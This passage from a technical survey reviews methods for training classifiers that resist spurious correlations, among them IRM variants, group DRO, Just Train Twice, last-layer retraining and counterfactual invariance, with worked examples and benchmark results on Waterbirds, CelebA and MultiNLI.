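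The bad two-bit predictor fails this test because when it outputs 0.29, the true averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Calibration therefore closes the gap between IRMv1 and IRM, at least with enough data to estimate the averages. It doesn't reduce the number of environments needed, since the predictor based on A + B is perfectly calibrated in both training environments.

### Reversing the condition

Huh and Baidya trace IRMv1's weakness to the form of its constraint. With squared error and an output $o$, the constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[oY] = \mathbb{E}[o^2]$ in each environment. It can be met even if both expectations change from one environment to the next.

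Their method, MRI, reverses IRM's condition by requiring the average output for a given label, rather than the average label for a given output, to be the same across environments. The practical version requires only that $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ be equal across environments. For a linear model, this constraint is linear and the resulting problem has a single minimum, whereas IRMv1's constraints are curves that can cross at several points. In the two-bit problem, $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ is $pc + qd$, which is the same for two different values of $d$ only if $q = 0$.

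Huh and Baidya prove that the practical version removes all the spurious features from a linear predictor if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments vary enough. Unlike the theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues for IRM, this result doesn't assume binary labels or normal noise. But it assumes the same number of environments, and with only two, the method again fails to remove A + B.

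The new condition also requires the distributions of the label and the invariant features to be the same in every environment. The toxin example violates this because the variance of $Y$ doubles between environments. In that example, $\mathbb{E}[oY]$ is $(a + 2b)s$, which is constant across environments only if $a = -2b$, and the best rule with $a = -2b$ predicts zero.

The following table compares the methods on the two small problems, assuming exact data, linear rules and unlimited penalties. It gives half the squared error for the two-bit problem and the full squared error for the toxin example at $s = 10$.

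| Method | Weights on digit, colour | Loss, colour wrong 90% of the time | Weights on exposure, instrument | Error, instrument reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.06, 0.94 | 73.6 |
| IRMv1 | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.38 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| IRM's full definition, or calibration | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 1, 0 | 10 |
| Risk extrapolation | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 0, 1 | 81 |
| MRI | 0.80, 0 | 0.18 | 0, 0 | 20 |

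Risk extrapolation and MRI solve the two-bit problem by assuming that something else stays constant, and they fail when it doesn't. The full definition solves both problems but is the hardest to apply to a neural network.

In experiments with image networks, MRI came close to the ideal on a new data set of wave patterns and did well on coloured digits. One comparison used 10% label noise, and the colour matched the label all the time in one training environment and 80% of the time in the other. Test accuracy was 90% for MRI, 91% for IRMv1 and 80% for ERM. MRI's loss was much lower, at 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 and 0.73 for ERM. Huh and Baidya conclude that accuracy alone can hide a failure to become invariant, as it does in the two-bit model.

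IRMv1 reached 91% accuracy only when Huh and Baidya enforced the constraint with an augmented Lagrangian, which keeps a running correction for past violations instead of relying on a very large $\lambda$. With the usual penalty, it fell to 52%, about the same as guessing. Some of IRMv1's poor reputation may therefore come from how people optimize it. On two collections of real photographs, one of them the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues, neither MRI nor IRMv1 was significantly better than ERM. Huh and Baidya attribute this to a lack of overlap between the environments.

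### Discarding surplus information

IRM also has difficulty when an animal's shape perfectly determines its label. Any rule that makes no training errors is then optimal in every training environment, so the penalty is no higher for a rule that also uses the background than for one that uses only shape.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add a preference for features with low entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a quantity is, so a representation that keeps both the animal and the background usually has higher entropy than one that keeps only the animal. Their method covers linear classifiers.

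Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, extend the idea by penalizing the entropy that remains once the label is known, $H(Z \mid Y)$. They suppose that IRM has learned a mixture

$$Z = aZ_{\text{inv}} + bZ_{\text{sp}}$$

of an invariant feature and a spurious one that happened to look invariant in training. The two are independent given the label, and all three quantities have variance 1 given the label, which implies that $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A known inequality then says that

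$$H(Z \mid Y) \ge a^2 H(Z_{\text{inv}} \mid Y) + b^2 H(Z_{\text{sp}} \mid Y).$$

If the invariant feature has lower entropy than the spurious one, the right-hand side is smallest when $b = 0$. Limiting the entropy of $Z$ to that of the invariant feature therefore removes the spurious feature.

The proof is correct, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the invariant feature has the lower entropy. If the spurious feature has the lower entropy, then by the same argument the entropy penalty removes the invariant feature instead. That could easily happen in practice, since one stretch of desert may look much like another while camels appear in many poses. The theorem also doesn't cover the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because normally distributed features with equal variance have equal entropy. Nguyen and colleagues report competitive accuracy on several data sets, but this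 could come from the entropy penalty acting as ordinary regularization, so it doesn't show that the assumption holds.

### Total-variation versions

Lai and Wang (2024) change the form of the penalty again in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*. They interpret the penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its domain that engineers use to remove noise from images. Here the function is the risk, which varies with the classifier. They average the absolute values of the gradients over the environments and then square the result, whereas IRMv1 averages the squared gradients.

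Suppose the gradient is 0.4 in one environment and 0 in the other. IRMv1's average of the squared gradients is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if both gradients are 0.2. The new penalty is 0.04 in both cases, so it is more tolerant of a single environment that differs from the rest. In image processing, this kind of penalty preserves sharp edges, and Lai and Wang hope it will similarly keep the risk flat across environments.

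However, both penalties are zero exactly when every gradient is zero, so with IRMv1's fixed classifier, the new penalty would also be zero for the bad two-bit predictor.

Lai and Wang prove that minimizing their objective can be equivalent to minimizing the worst-case risk over all environments if $\lambda$ may depend on the representation. For a representation with an average risk of 0.2, a worst-case risk of 0.3 and a penalty of 0.04, setting $\lambda$ to 2.5 makes the objective equal to the worst-case risk. The equivalence holds almost by construction, and finding the right $\lambda$ requires already knowing the worst-case risk. A further theorem requires the training environments to include every environment the model will meet. Lai and Wang suggest enlarging the training set with combinations of known environments, but the guarantee doesn't cover environments outside the enlarged set.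 The theory also assumes that the environment affects the risk only through the classifier, which is close to assuming that the representation is already invariant.

Their experiments show modest gains over IRM when both methods know the environments. On photographs of celebrities in which smiling was correlated with gender, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.5%. For models trained to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and tested on newer ones, the squared error fell from 0.82 to 0.44, which only matched ERM. A related version that infers the environments from other information did better, at 0.34. It also classified land cover in Africa most accurately after training on other continents, at 63.8% against 61.5% for ERM.

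Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose using a second set of parameters to set the varying $\lambda$. Training adjusts these parameters to increase the penalty, and adjusts the representation to reduce the total. They prove that any solution is a "semi-Nash equilibrium", in which the penalty is as large as possible for the chosen representation, and no other representation would give a lower total with its own penalty maximized. This restates what it means to solve the problem, and doesn't show that the solution works in a new environment. The maximization doesn't steer $\lambda$ towards the value that Lai and Wang's theorem requires, since a larger $\lambda$ always increases a positive penalty.

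They also prove that their algorithm converges if its $k$-th step has length $1/k^p$ with $p$ greater than 1. But the lengths of such steps add up to a finite number, about 1.64 when $p = 2$, so the parameters must converge whatever the objective is. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they converge to an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues report that their method beats the 2024 version in most of their experiments, but this is evidence only about the data sets they tested. The guarantees don't remove the limits found by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

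## Sagawa et al. (2020): protecting the worst-off group

IRM and its variants use differences between environments to identify unreliable features. Often, though, the analyst already suspects a particular feature, such as the background of a photograph. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019; usually cited as 2020) presents a method for this case. The analyst divides the training data into groups by label and suspect attribute, and training minimizes the loss on the group on which the model performs worst. The method needs no causal model and only one environment, but someone has to record the attribute for every training example.

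### The objective and the algorithm

Cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the smallest worst-group loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The model itself sees only the picture, so it doesn't need to know the group in use.

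The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore keeps a low loss no matter how the group proportions change, as long as the distribution of pictures within each group stays the same.

Arjovsky and colleagues had objected that worst-case training over environments only finds the best rule for some weighted average of them. This objection is much weaker when each group is a combination of label and attribute, such as cows on sand. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, every weighted average of the two countries has between 80% and 90% of its cows on grass. But a weighted average of the four groups can put half or all of the cows on sand.

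The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, and the weights add up to 1. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a group at random, and an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight.

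Suppose the four weights start at 0.25, $\eta_q$ is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a cow on sand with a loss of 2. That group's weight becomes $0.25 \times e^{0.2} \approx 0.305$, and rescaling gives 0.289 for cows on sand and 0.237 for each of the other groups. If the loss had been 0.1, the group's weight would have risen only to 0.252. If the losses stayed at 2 for cows on sand and 0.1 for the rest, ten draws from each group would raise the weight of cows on sand to 0.69. In practice, the model improves on cows on sand, so their loss falls and their weight stops growing.

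An older algorithm for the same objective picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found this approach unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the error of their own algorithm shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but their algorithm worked well on them and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

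### Birds, blond hair and negation words

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three data sets that have since become standard.

Sagawa et al. built their first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. The set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and just 56 waterbirds on land.

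The second task uses CelebA, an existing collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the suspect attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

The third uses MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used negation, so the words "no", "never", "nobody" and "nothing" became a cue for contradiction. The pairs are divided into six groups by label and by whether the second sentence contains one of these words. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, consists of those where the second sentence contains a negation word but still follows from the first.

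The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The table gives test results in per cent for networks pretrained on a large general collection of images or text.

| Regularization | Data set | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
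| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

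### Why a perfect fit leaves nothing to reweight

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing over ERM on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, although group DRO scored 17 points higher than ERM there. These networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones. Once the loss is close to zero on every example, the largest group loss is close to zero too, so the ERM solution is already nearly optimal for group DRO. The group weights also stop changing, because each update multiplies them by about $e^0 = 1$, and multiplying a gradient of almost zero by a larger weight would change very little anyway. But a network can memorize 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps it classify new ones.

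Fixed weights have the same problem. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights clearly affected the models early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished by the end. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained this theoretically for models that can separate the training data. As with geometric skew, neither extra copies of an example nor extra weight on it moves the max-margin boundary.

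Regularization changes this by preventing a perfect fit, so the objective determines which errors remain. Sagawa and colleagues either raised the usual penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 or more, or stopped training after one pass through the pictures (three passes through the sentences). With the strong penalty, ERM's training accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.6% on average but only 35.7% in the worst group. Group DRO kept the worst group at 97.5%, and most of that accuracy carried over to new pictures. Regularization without group DRO made ERM much less accurate on its worst group.

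Small groups still lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss during training, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

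With regularization, weighting each group by the inverse of its size did nearly as well on images as group DRO's adaptive weights, but on MultiNLI it reached only 64.8% worst-group accuracy, below ERM's 66.4%. Giving groups equal weight doesn't equalize their losses if some groups are harder than others. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weights lead to the group DRO solution, but finding them is as hard as solving the original problem. For nonconvex losses, such weights may not exist. In their counterexample with two data points, group DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

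Later papers reported better results for simple balancing. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that discarding majority examples worked in very large networks where upweighting the minority failed. A possible reason, based on the cow example with geometric skew, is that discarding most of the 1,000 cows and camels on their usual background also discards most of the half-hidden ones, which had made the background so useful to the max-margin classifier. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, reported that balancing the classes or groups is competitive with the specialized methods. On Waterbirds, subsampling to equal groups leaves at most 224 of the 4,795 training pictures, yet it gives a worst-group accuracy of about 89%.

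MultiNLI may also be a poor test of these methods. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared how well a reweighted model and an ERM model predict the labels in the worst test group. The log ratio of the reweighted model's likelihood to the ERM model's was 2.39 on CelebA and 1.32 on Waterbirds, but −0.15 on MultiNLI. Reweighting didn't help on MultiNLI, which suggests that the negation cue isn't the main reason the worst group is hard.

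### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example with its group takes a lot of work. For a classifier of toxic comments, someone would have to note every demographic group that each comment mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a network's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the rare groups. Its method, JTT, trains a first network with ERM and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data with those examples repeated many times. The first network's training has to stop early because a network that fits every training example makes no mistakes to collect.

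On Waterbirds, the collected mistakes contained far more of the rare groups than the training set did.

| Group | Training pictures | ERM test accuracy | Share of the mistakes, relative to share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% | 15.9 times |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% | 7.0 times |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 2.4 times |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 0.02 times |

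These figures imply that about half of the mistakes were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Liu and colleagues think this is because waterbirds are rare overall. Removing these examples from the set of mistakes lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing every mistake with a random picture from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the mix of groups, not by finding especially instructive pictures.

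Across four data sets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. The share ranged from about 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments, a set of online comments.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied what a network trained with ERM learns about the birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on the same birds against plain grey.

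| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it did badly on such images. But when the background was removed, it recognized the birds almost as well as a network trained on balanced data.

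Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network with ERM, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on a small set in which all the groups are equally large. The last layer only computes weighted sums of the features, so fitting it amounts to a logistic regression and takes minutes even for large image collections. They took the balanced set from the validation data.

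The next table compares the methods by worst-group accuracy in per cent. The results come from the papers named above. The ERM figures are from Liu and colleagues, who report 72.6% on Waterbirds. Other papers report 60% to 75% for ERM on the same dataset, so small differences between methods mean little.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | To choose the model | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
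| Upweighting rare groups | All training and validation data | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| JTT | To choose the model | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 |
| DFR | To choose the model and fit the last layer | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | All training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

DFR's lead on Waterbirds may not extend to other datasets. Bell and colleagues found that in one large set of published results, DFR ranked first on Waterbirds but second-worst on NICO++, another image benchmark.

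### Does ordinary training learn the wrong features?

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ERM learns good enough features on the popular benchmarks, and that the problem is the weights the last layer gives them. This is consistent with the linear analysis of Nagarajan and colleagues, in which the classifier relied on the spurious feature even though it received the reliable one as a separate input. Much of the work on invariance, including IRM, instead assumes that ERM learns poor features and that the whole network needs a different kind of training.

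The networks tested on Waterbirds could have learned to recognize birds from the general image collection they were first trained on, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pictures with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed something harder to recognize that determined the label. When the halves always agreed in training, the networks got every example wrong in the worst group of mismatched pictures. A new last layer still recovered the label well if the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When just 1% of the training pictures were mismatched, a new last layer worked in all three cases.

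ERM can suppress a useful feature when a much simpler one predicts the label perfectly. Retraining the last layer also has limits, even when the network has learned the useful feature. In a standard network, it raised the share of pictures classified by shape instead of texture from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on images without their usual textures raised that share to 81%.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated a puzzling report that retraining helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They varied the group balance of the two datasets separately. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was usually close to that of a whole network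 trained with ERM at the same balance. This supports the view that the features were adequate and that DFR works mostly because of the balanced data.

None of this shows which features to trust. In the toxin example, the exposure and the instrument reading are both available from the start, yet pooled training puts nearly all the weight on the instrument. DFR finds better weights because someone supplies data without the correlation.

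### Labels for choosing the model

JTT doesn't use group labels in training, but it needs them to decide when to stop the first network and how many times to repeat the examples that network misclassifies. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both below ERM's scores in the table. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still used group labels to select the final version of every method it compared, including those designed to do without them.

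Defenders can reply that a few labels are enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with only 119 labelled validation images, though it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. Kirichenko and colleagues say that anyone with such labels should use them to improve the model as well as to choose it.

But the Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background. They could do this only because they made the pictures themselves, and they warned that choosing a model would be harder with a skewed validation set. A random sample of 119 pictures with the same mix as the training set would contain one or two waterbirds on land.

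Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the harder case, where data is scarce and the correlation is also strong in the validation set. They found that the rare groups were too small for reliable model selection. Group DRO and DFR generally did worse than methods that use explanations of a network's decisions to correct it. The most consistent of these methods adds altered versions of the training pictures, but Bender helped invent it, so that result needs independent confirmation.

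### Attributes that nobody named

Group DRO can protect only the groups that someone defines. In the pneumonia study, the researchers could have used hospital and diagnosis as groups, but they learned only afterwards that two departments of the same hospital used different scanners.

The groups don't have to be defined exactly. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM. The result is encouraging for an analyst with a good proxy, but lipstick is a very close proxy for gender in these pictures.

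Group DRO's guarantee also doesn't cover changes within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species in the rare group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy.

Removing one cue can also make a model rely on another, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analysed a related effect in a linear model trained on examples edited to randomize a known cue. Suppose the model gives shape a weight of 1, the background 2 and a photographer's watermark 1.5. A cow on sand with the usual watermark scores 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model classifies it correctly. After training on examples with randomized watermarks, the model ignores the watermark, so the same cow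 scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is misclassified.

Alavi proves that covering more cues never lowers the worst accuracy over all combinations of cues, even though it can harm particular groups in this way. In the example, a cow on sand with the wrong watermark was already misclassified, and its score improves from −2.5 to −1. The model classifies every combination correctly only when shape outweighs the remaining cues combined. In this example, both the background and the watermark must be covered to meet that condition, so an analyst who knew about only one of them could not protect every group.

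## Veitch et al. (2021): predictions that do not change when an attribute does

Group DRO uses a recorded attribute to form groups. Another approach is to require that no prediction change when the attribute does. Developers of language software often test for this directly, for example by changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" in a restaurant review and checking whether the predicted sentiment changes.

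Veitch and colleagues study these checks, known as stress tests. When they wrote, it was unclear whether passing the tests makes a model more accurate in a new environment, or how to train a model to pass them when altered examples are hard to produce. Swapping one word is easy, but automatically reversing the sentiment of a whole document is difficult. They find that both answers depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

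### Counterfactual invariance

Let $Z$ be the attribute that shouldn't matter, and let $X(z)$ be the input we would have seen if $Z$ had been $z$ and everything else had been the same. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z',$$

except perhaps in cases of probability zero. This is a condition on individual inputs, and it involves inputs that don't exist. A customer who liked her shoes wrote one review, and nobody can see the review she would have written if she had hated them. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that show up in ordinary data. They use two examples.

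In the causal example, a model predicts from a product review's text whether readers will vote the review helpful. The text causes the votes, and the attribute is the review's sentiment. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the model's prediction, although it shouldn't. In the anti-causal example, a model predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the review. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the attribute is the film's genre. Replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, an actor in romances, changes the prediction.

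Veitch and colleagues split the text of a review into three parts by each part's causal links to the attribute and the label. They therefore don't need to list everything in the review that might matter, such as its topic, tone and quality of writing, a list that could never be complete.

| Part of the text | Helpful votes (causal) | Star rating (anti-causal) |
|---|---|---|
| $X_Z^\perp$, which the attribute doesn't affect | The topic | Praise that suits any genre |
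| $X_Y^\perp$, which has no causal link to the label | Cheerful wording that doesn't help readers | Words that only indicate the genre |
| $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, which has causal links to both | Extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer | "Sandler", if his comedies are good and his other films bad |

The main arrows in the causal graph are

$$X_Z^\perp \to Y, \qquad Z \to X_{Y \wedge Z} \to Y, \qquad Z \to X_Y^\perp,$$

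and in the anti-causal graph they are

$$Y \to X_Z^\perp, \qquad Y \to X_{Y \wedge Z} \leftarrow Z, \qquad Z \to X_Y^\perp.$$

In both graphs, confounding or selection can also link $Z$ and $Y$. An ordinary model then relies on $X_Y^\perp$, because this part of the text reveals the attribute, which helps to predict the label. An invariant predictor depends only on $X_Z^\perp$.

The association between $Y$ and $Z$ is "purely spurious" if the rest of the text, including $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, adds no information about the label once $X_Z^\perp$ and $Z$ are known. Several of the results below need this assumption.

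### What invariance looks like in ordinary data

Veitch and colleagues prove that every counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies a statistical condition that anyone can check if the data include $Z$ or a proxy for it.

| Direction | Why $Y$ and $Z$ are associated | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding, selection or both | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |
| Causal | Confounding, without selection | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ |
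| Causal | Selection, without confounding, and purely spurious | $f(X)$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$ |

Each line follows from its graph. In the anti-causal graph, $Z$ and $X_Z^\perp$ could be associated through a confounder $U$ ($Z \leftarrow U \to Y \to X_Z^\perp$), a selection condition $S$ ($Z \to S \leftarrow Y \to X_Z^\perp$) or the shared part of the text ($Z \to X_{Y\wedge Z} \leftarrow Y \to X_Z^\perp$). All three paths pass through $Y$ and leave it by the arrow to $X_Z^\perp$, so conditioning on $Y$ blocks all three. Given $Y$, $Z$ is therefore independent of $X_Z^\perp$ and of any prediction based only on $X_Z^\perp$.

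Suppose, for example, that half of the reviews are of romantic comedies, 90% of them favourable, and half are of horror films, 10% of them favourable. Words of praise appear in 80% of favourable reviews and 20% of unfavourable ones, whatever the genre. Among favourable reviews, the rate of praise is therefore the same in both genres, as the signature requires. But when favourable and unfavourable reviews are combined, praise appears in 74% of romantic comedy reviews and 26% of horror reviews. Requiring predictions to be independent of genre would rule out a model that relied only on praise, even though that model is invariant.

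In the causal graph with confounding, the opposite mistake is possible. Suppose that all book reviews are upbeat, that no clothing reviews are, and that half of each are detailed, so detail is independent of tone. Readers find 90% of detailed book reviews and 50% of brief ones helpful, compared with 60% and 20% for clothing. Among the helpful reviews, 64% of the upbeat ones and 75% of the others are detailed. Readers rarely find brief clothing reviews helpful, so a helpful clothing review is more likely to be detailed than a helpful book review. Looking only at helpful reviews therefore creates an association between detail and tone, and requiring independence given the label would penalize the model for using detail.

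### Two penalties, and a gap

To train a model towards the signature, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. When $Y$ and $Z$ each take two values, the marginal penalty is

$$\text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big),$$

and the conditional penalty is

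$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big).$$

The marginal penalty suits causal problems with confounding, and the conditional penalty suits the other two cases. Unlike IRM, this method needs data from only one environment. But the analyst has to name the attribute, record it, and know the causal structure, because they can't tell from the data alone which penalty is right.

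Reducing the penalty to zero doesn't guarantee invariance, because the signature describes whole distributions and invariance must hold for each input. Suppose half of a shop's reviews are about shoes and half about hats, the same share of each is upbeat, and a model predicts "helpful" for upbeat shoe reviews and gloomy hat reviews. The model predicts "helpful" for half of the upbeat reviews and half of the gloomy ones, so its predictions are independent of sentiment. Yet changing the sentiment of any review reverses its prediction. The signature can also mislead if the training data lack some values of $Z$, or if the graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and $X$.

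Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data, and hope that the penalty will help in practice. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved that no set of independence conditions limits how often a prediction would change if $Z$ did. They also compare counterfactual invariance with a weaker definition, modelled on work by Quinzan and colleagues from 2022, which requires only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when $Z$ changes. The model for shoes and hats can satisfy the weaker definition too.

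Fawkes and Evans have a second, more pessimistic result for models whose variables are all discrete. In almost all such models, an invariant predictor can use only variables that $Z$ doesn't influence, directly or indirectly. If $Z$ influences every variable, the only invariant predictor makes the same prediction for every input. But the exceptions may matter. For example, a model that treats a whole review as one variable is an exception if the review's topic doesn't depend on its sentiment.

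When $Z$ is a protected attribute such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a decision about a person would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The marginal signature is then demographic parity, which requires that each group receive each prediction equally often. The conditional signature is equalized odds, which requires the same among people who share a true label. Researchers had treated these as competing criteria because they usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure, but they leave open whether one should choose a fairness criterion this way. If sex and race influence nearly everything on record about a person, as many researchers argue, Fawkes and Evans' second result suggests that a counterfactually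 fair predictor could use almost none of that information.

### Accuracy in a new environment

To connect invariance with distribution shift, Veitch and colleagues hold the causal relationships fixed and let the confounder's distribution or the selection rule change, as when a shop begins to sell more books. They also require each label to be as common in the new environment as in training.

Under these shifts, they prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in training is also the invariant predictor with the lowest risk in the new environment. The theorem covers squared error and cross-entropy, and it requires one of the following:

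- The problem is anti-causal.
- The problem is causal, with selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.
- The problem is causal, with confounding but no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to the effect of $X_Z^\perp$.

In the proof of the anti-causal case, the best invariant predictor depends on $P(Y \mid X_Z^\perp)$, which follows by Bayes' rule from $P(X_Z^\perp \mid Y)$ and $P(Y)$. The causal relationships fix the first, and the second is the same by assumption. In the film example, a model that relied only on praise would be right 80% of the time, whatever the association between genre and rating. The most accurate rule in training uses genre and is right 90% of the time, but it would be right 10% of the time if the association reversed.

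The condition about adding effects is needed because a confounder can change the text's effect on the outcome. If detail made book reviews more helpful but had no effect for clothing, the relation between detail and helpful votes would depend on how many books the shop sells, and no single predictor could be best for every mix of products.

The theorem compares invariant predictors only with each other. A predictor that isn't invariant may do better in every environment. Suppose a certain joke appears only in favourable reviews of comedies. Any review containing the joke is then favourable, whatever the environment. But the joke would disappear if the film's genre were changed to horror, so an invariant predictor can't use it.

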